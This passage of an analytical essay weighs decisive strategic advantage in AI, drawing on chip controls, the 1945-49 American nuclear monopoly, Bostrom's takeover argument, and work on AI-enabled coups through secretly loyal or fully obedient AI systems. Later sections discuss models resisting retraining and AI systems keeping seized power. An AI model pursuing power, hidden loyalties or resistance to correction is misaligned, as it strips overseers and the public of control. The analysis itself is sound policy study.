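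The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to establish. Anthropic points out that managers at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint, and that one executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". They are well placed to know, but they also want to buy the chips. American laboratories also have more money, so they would probably have more compute than Chinese ones even without controls. Several years of controls have not kept Chinese models more than a few months behind American ones.

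Supporters of controls reply that smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation offered many ways around them. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the American government and American laboratories moved against all three in November. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could now fall as much as nine months behind.

That forecast makes 2027 a useful test of the case for early chip policy. If the Chinese lag stays at three or four months even after the loopholes are closed, compute matters less than that case assumes. If the lag grows to nine months, the case looks much stronger. But a longer lag wouldn't show whether chips or copying had mattered more, because the US government and the laboratories restricted both at the same time.

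### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Public rankings leave out models that companies keep private, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with such models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. China's real lag may therefore be longer than 93 days, although Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models private. Unreleased models are especially relevant to the question of decisive advantage because a laboratory can use them for its own research before anyone outside has seen them.

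If AI makes research faster, leads may start to compound, as in the models of Bostrom and Davidson. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports one sign that this may be starting. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI had published its successive models' loss on its own code, and METR calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Ordinary scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

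The figures cover only OpenAI and one kind of text, and they don't show why the company's progress sped up. OpenAI could have spent much more on compute, or its researchers could have found an unusually good idea. They also don't show that OpenAI was widening its lead, because its competitors may have sped up too.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its own progress. In October, according to the news site Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and more investment in the organisation. But The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said that AI helping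 to build its successors was a major factor in the recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. Google released Carbon and Neon after Argon, so the later statement covers newer models. AI could also have been a major factor without visibly accelerating progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed down. The October account is more informative because it is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of successes in an interview. Carbon did score nine points more than Argon only four weeks later, but three weeks after that, Neon added just one point.

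A lead compounds only if AI helps the leader more than it helps the followers. The lags Raschka measured don't show this yet. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and the two latest Kimi models were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. Mozilla even found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

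However, the gap in capability can grow even if a follower stays the same number of months behind. If the frontier were moving seven times as fast as before, a follower three months behind would be missing as much progress as the leaders used to make in 21 months.

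## How much choice the holder of an advantage has

A government or laboratory that could dominate everyone else would still have to decide whether or not to do it, unless its laws, its allies or the training of its AI systems had already ruled out one of those options. The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

### How the United States came to have the only bombs

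Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that three countries decided to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Britain put its own work aside in 1943 and joined the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner. The Soviet effort stayed small until August 1945. The British and Americans feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt to build one. The American monopoly was therefore a by-product of decisions made for another reason. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to get the bomb before Hitler did, and as a result his successor, Harry Truman, had a weapon that Stalin didn't.

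Truman's government then tried to keep it that way. According to the Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, Truman announced that the United States would not share the secret of the bomb, and officials tried to buy up the world's known uranium. This failed because the Soviet Union could mine uranium at home and in Czechoslovakia. (The Pentagon blacked out the name of the report's author, who was almost certainly the political scientist George Quester.)

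The arsenal was small at first. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives these figures:

| Year | American bombs | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Stalin orders a crash programme |
| 1946 | 11 | The Baruch Plan; Congress puts atomic weapons under civilian control |
| 1947 | 32 | An official board recommends being ready to strike first |
| 1948 | 110 | Truman sends bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis |
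| 1949 | 235 | The first Soviet test |

Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives lower estimates of the stockpile, with 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 towards the end of 1948. Some of the difference may depend on what counts as a bomb, since in early 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven, none of them assembled.

Delivering the bombs was also hard. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds, so only the largest bombers could carry one, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. By late 1948 the air force had modified 60 bombers to carry them. Their crews would have needed five or six days to prepare, collect the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and fly on to a base within range.

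### What the bombs could have done

American planners did not expect to win a war with atomic bombs alone. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes Pincher, the first plan for war with the Soviet Union, from 1946. The air force would bomb Soviet industry from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the navy blockaded Soviet ports and the United States mobilised for an invasion. The planners hoped the bombing would make the invasion unnecessary, but they did not count on it.

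In 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, studied what an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would achieve. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without defeating the country, and thought the bombing might strengthen the population's will to fight. The war plan that followed assumed that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe anyway. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa and fight their way back, much as they had from 1942 to 1945. Holloway thinks, from fragmentary evidence, that Soviet planners expected roughly the same war.

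If the planners were right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage. The Office of Net Assessment report gives some reasons to doubt them. Japan had surrendered after losing two cities, and Stalin was very much afraid of the bomb, though he pretended to be unimpressed. In addition, the arsenal was small partly because the government had chosen not to make it bigger. The government expanded it after the tensions over Berlin in 1948, and by Gartner's figures it grew sevenfold between 1947 and 1949.

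The comparison with Japan is weak, though, because Japan was already losing the war and had no army that could occupy Western Europe in return. The Americans had hoped that the monopoly would make Stalin more willing to compromise at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, but he became more stubborn because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered one. But the United States expected to lose Paris even though it could destroy seventy cities, so the monopoly did not put complete world domination within its reach.

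### The advocates of striking first

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), lists the advocates Quester discusses. They include Winston Churchill, then out of office, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard, and Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project.

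The best-developed case came from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He wanted the United States to threaten war unless the Soviet Union renounced atomic weapons, and he would have carried out the threat. He reasoned that a war in which only one side had atomic weapons would be terrible, but much less terrible than a later war in which both sides had them. He wanted a world government to follow, since a single war would not stop other countries from building bombs. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, the same reasoning led him to favour compromise, and he later became a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons.

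Inside the government, the idea got as far as the president. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, an evaluation board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered what the new weapons meant for American defence. The board concluded in its December 1947 report, which Gentile quotes, that "Offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider a change of policy, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that he would see them. In a covering letter, the defence secretary, James Forrestal, discussed legislation that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty to order an atomic strike to stop a coming attack.

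Truman did not adopt the policy. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

Historians disagree about how serious the interest in preventive war was. Quester finds it remarkable that so few responsible people raised the idea and so many dismissed it without consideration. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than most scholars have realised, and admits that his research changed his mind. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), a discussion of Trachtenberg's book, Betts finds him a little too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war. Jervis doubts his habit of fitting scattered evidence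 into a coherent strategy, because leaders often improvise and follow contradictory policies.

Gentile's documents support Trachtenberg on the armed forces and Quester on the White House. Preventive war passes part of Capoccia and Kelemen's test for alternatives to what happened, since senior people discussed it and put it before the president. But Capoccia and Kelemen also ask whether the people involved rejected it only narrowly, and there is no sign that Truman came close to choosing it.

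### The offer to give the bomb up

Some officials and scientists wanted to put the bomb under international control. The physicist Niels Bohr had appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for this before the first bomb test. In 1946 the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal Report set out a plan, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations that June. An international body would control the materials for making bombs and run every country's dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would destroy its weapons.

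Besides fearing that the West would outvote him, Stalin had reasons to object to foreign managers and inspectors in a closed country, and he wanted his own bomb. The plan was also less generous than it looked, as the Office of Net Assessment report points out. American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb, so the United States would probably have won the race to rearm if the agreement ever collapsed, and it would have had that advantage in every later crisis.

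Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), conclude from this that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a share of the benefits once the United States is clearly going to win has the same problem. However, a country with a true decisive strategic advantage would not need the other side's consent. Stalin could refuse Baruch's offer because the United States was unable or unwilling to impose it.

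### Whether Truman had a choice

The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. The test came twenty months later than Stalin's government had planned but several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the explosion. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe the Soviet Union had tested a bomb until they saw further evidence.

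There are several explanations for why the United States had not acted before then. The arsenal was small, the armies of the West were weak, and most officials thought they had more time. Quester thinks each of these played some part but none is enough to explain it. If the government had wanted to preserve its monopoly by force, it could have built more bombs and kept more soldiers. He thinks the most important reason was that Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars. He argues in his book that a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

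Later events give this some support. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of December 1949, while the United States had 235 bombs that year and 369 the next. The American arsenal grew more than thirtyfold between 1946 and 1950, yet Truman's policy on preventive war did not change. If a shortage of bombs had been the main restraint, that restraint should have weakened as the arsenal grew. But Western Europe remained in danger during those years, so fear of losing it could also explain why Truman never attacked.

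Public opinion probably mattered less than it seems. People in the West were tired of rationing and resisted higher military spending, which helped to keep the forces small. But Americans did not know how strong their own country was. In a 1949 speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials knew whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon had written the law that put the weapons in civilian hands, and even he could not discuss the number in public. If a laboratory keeps its best AI models to itself, voters and legislators may know equally little about what the laboratory could do.

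The armed forces obeyed the president, but nothing comparable would have restrained him. When General Anderson publicly called for preventive war, his superiors dismissed him. If Truman had wanted such a war, the same chain of command would have carried it out unless enough officers had refused. The institutions of the time therefore left most of the choice to the president.

Later presidents showed similar caution. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that the country could safely dominate one. This suggests that leaders hold back when they doubt that they would win without unbearable losses, but it is much weaker evidence of how a leader without that doubt would act.

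Truman's restraint was easier to predict than the date of the Soviet bomb. Russell regretted that the United States was probably too democratic and humane to ever do what he was urging. A predictable government is still free to act otherwise, but this case shows how much it can matter who holds the advantage. Few people think Hitler would have shown the same restraint if he had held the only atomic bombs. Here the earlier decisions about who would try to build a bomb, and how hard, did much to determine how its first owner would use it.

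### Whether a superintelligent holder would be less restrained

Bostrom expects less restraint from a superintelligent AI because it would seek more resources, would have no partners who might betray it, and would lose little in winning. The American case also helps to weigh these reasons.

The war plans show why it matters how much more power the holder of an advantage wants. The United States would probably have lost its allies in Western Europe if it had started a preventive war. Few governments would risk so much for more power, but an AI system with the limitless appetite Bostrom describes might.

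Disloyal partners are less relevant to the American case. Truman faced disagreement rather than conspiracy, mostly from people who wanted him to be more aggressive. Division inside a government can push a reluctant leader towards war as well as restrain an eager one, so a lack of internal disputes would not necessarily make an AI system more dangerous.

The most worrying of the three is that the holder might be able to use its advantage with little bloodshed. Dialogue Review, summarising Bostrom's chapter, suggests that a first strike in the late 1940s would have meant bombing about twenty Soviet cities. If Quester is right that the United States held back mainly because starting such a war was horrifying, a holder that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would lose the main restraint. Truman's government did not object to supremacy itself. It kept the secret of the bomb, tried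 to corner the supply of uranium, and proposed a treaty that would have left American engineers with a head start. It seems to have been unwilling to secure supremacy by violence, which AI might make unnecessary.

Bostrom's comparison between the United States in 1948 and an AI system has some weaknesses. The United States probably could not have dominated the world then, so its behaviour doesn't show that people with that power would hold back. Bostrom is comparing people who were unsure of winning with a machine that is sure, and that difference in confidence might explain their behaviour better than the difference between people and machines. An AI system also need not have unlimited desires. Americans had learned their aversion to starting wars, and developers can try to train a similar value into a model. Finally, many systems with different instructions and owners might hold the advantage,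 rather than a single agent.

According to the Modern War Institute essay, the AI case is harder than the nuclear one because a bomb has no aims of its own. Controlling nuclear weapons means controlling people, but whoever has a superintelligent AI must also control the AI. There is also no equivalent of the paper filters that detected the Soviet nuclear test, and people may take some time to agree that superintelligence exists. A laboratory could therefore hold a decisive advantage for months without knowing it, and miss the chance to make a considered choice.

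### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that needing other people's cooperation has always limited rulers' power, and that AI could remove that need. A small group could then seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person alone. Someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to them, and an army or ministry could later buy and trust those systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the takeover, develop weapons or break into other people's computers.

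In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that the duty to refuse illegal orders spreads power through an organisation. Even when an order's legality is only doubtful, officials can delay and question it, whereas an AI workforce trained for "complete obedience" would not.

A simple calculation shows how much this could change. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of $n$ people, and each of them independently has a probability $r$ of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

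$$(1-r)^n$$

If $r$ is 10 per cent, an order that needs 12 people has a 28 per cent chance of meeting no refusal, and one that needs 50 people has about half a per cent. Suppose instead that copies of one AI model do all the work, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its training makes it refuse. The copies will all do the same thing, so the chance that none refuses is 90 per cent however many there are.

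Real soldiers decide less independently than this because they watch each other, and one refusal doesn't always stop an order. But the example also shows that developers could restore the limit by training the model to refuse reliably. Every copy would then refuse, and an AI army could be harder to turn against the public than a human one. Whether to obey, which thousands of people once decided separately when the order came, would depend mostly on what a few people on a training team did months or years earlier.

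A coup of this kind might also fail to give its leader power. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader points out that the leader would have to trust the AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep them in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. The leader would have made the important choice by handing over control, and would have little choice afterwards.

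A company might build such a force without anyone noticing. Davidson thinks the most politically dangerous kind of progress comes from better software, because it needs no new data centres that outsiders can see. If the company also kept its best systems to itself, a few hundred or a few thousand people could control an enormously powerful technology.

### What would still bind a holder

Nobody outside could stop the holder of a decisive strategic advantage, so only the people who share control, the AI systems that carry out orders, or the holder's own goals could restrain it.

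**Law and divided control** can survive the loss of outside enforcement, but only if several bodies inside the state or company each have real power. For example, a company's board, a government agency and a court might each have to approve any change to how the most powerful systems are trained. This works until one of them can use the AI against the others. These checks could also be too slow. Davidson expects that technology and political crises might move ten times as fast, so that a one-day delay in a government decision would do as much harm as a ten-day delay does now. At that rate, a two-year court case would end after the equivalent of twenty years of events. Letting a single leader decide would be faster, but it would remove the division of power. Davidson prefers to give legislatures and governments their own AI systems so that they can keep up.

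**Public commitments** lose most of their force once other countries can't punish the holder for breaking them. They might still matter to its own citizens and officials, if the holder still depended on those people. But a holder can also reinterpret its promises. In 1947, for example, the board under Compton proposed revising the American idea of aggression so that striking first would count as defence.

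**Dependence on allies** would probably disappear too. In the 1940s it was a strong restraint on the United States, because American bombers needed foreign bases and a war would have been fought over European cities. When Truman gave the impression in November 1950 that he might let his commander use the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to be reassured. The Netherlands and Taiwan could now use their place in the chip supply chain to demand a share in controlling the resulting AI systems. Once the holder can make everything itself, the two countries would have to rely on whatever control they had already secured.

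**The values trained into AI systems** could be the longest-lasting restraint on the holder, because they need no outsider to enforce them. A model that refused to help with an illegal takeover would still refuse when no foreign government could object. But a holder with full control of the model could usually retrain it, or train a replacement without those values. To prevent this, other people would have to control the training, or the model would have to resist being changed. A model that resists changes is dangerous if its values turn out to be wrong. AI-enforced constitutions carry the same risk. So this restraint will last only if developers get the values right and someone divides control over training before anyone gains the advantage.

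**Fear of losing the advantage** works in the other direction, and pushes the holder to act. Suppose that domination is worth $V$ to the holder, that taking over would cost $K_0$ now and $K_1$ in a year's time, and that there is a chance $h$ of losing the advantage in the meantime. If losing it would simply leave the holder with nothing gained, then waiting is better when

$$(1-h)(V-K_1) > V-K_0$$

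With $V$ at 100, $K_0$ at 40 and $K_1$ at 25, the holder should wait if $h$ is below 20 per cent. If it expected a rival to dominate it afterwards, and so to lose another 100, it should wait only if $h$ is below about 9 per cent.

So a holder whose lead keeps growing has more freedom than one whose lead is about to run out. It can wait, consult others and change its mind. A temporary advantage leaves much less time and makes restraint look risky. The American case fits the calculation to some extent, since the arsenal was growing and the CIA expected the monopoly to last for years, so there seemed to be little risk in waiting. The calculation doesn't apply to a holder that thinks domination isn't worth what it would take, as Truman apparently did. But even a cautious country can take large risks when it thinks its position is weakening. In 1962 the United States accepted a risk of nuclear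 war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a state might accept a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

### The commitments of 2026

Companies and governments made several promises in 2026 that bear on these restraints. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December Reuters reported that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

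Auditors with enough access could look for secret loyalties in AI systems or notice that a few executives had kept the best systems for themselves. They would have to do so before anyone gained a decisive advantage, because afterwards a company could dismiss them. The deadlines also apply to companies, but the holder may well be a government, and a president who wanted obedient AI systems would not have to hire an auditor.

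OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If every leading laboratory kept to such limits, none could easily gain a decisive advantage while the others waited. The limits would therefore apply before any laboratory held such an advantage, but they would not protect against a laboratory that had secretly exceeded them.

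Measuring the limits is also hard. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, deals more directly with obedience. Since October it has asked models to treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A boundary against helping anyone seize power illegally could stop a customer or a government department from using the models to do so. It would protect less well against OpenAI's own leaders, because they can change the boundaries.

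The American and Chinese governments may have agreed to limit their own military use of AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. If both armies kept to this, a leader who wanted to misuse them would still need the cooperation of some people, who could refuse. But Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The agreement might also allow one officer to approve the decisions of a million machines.
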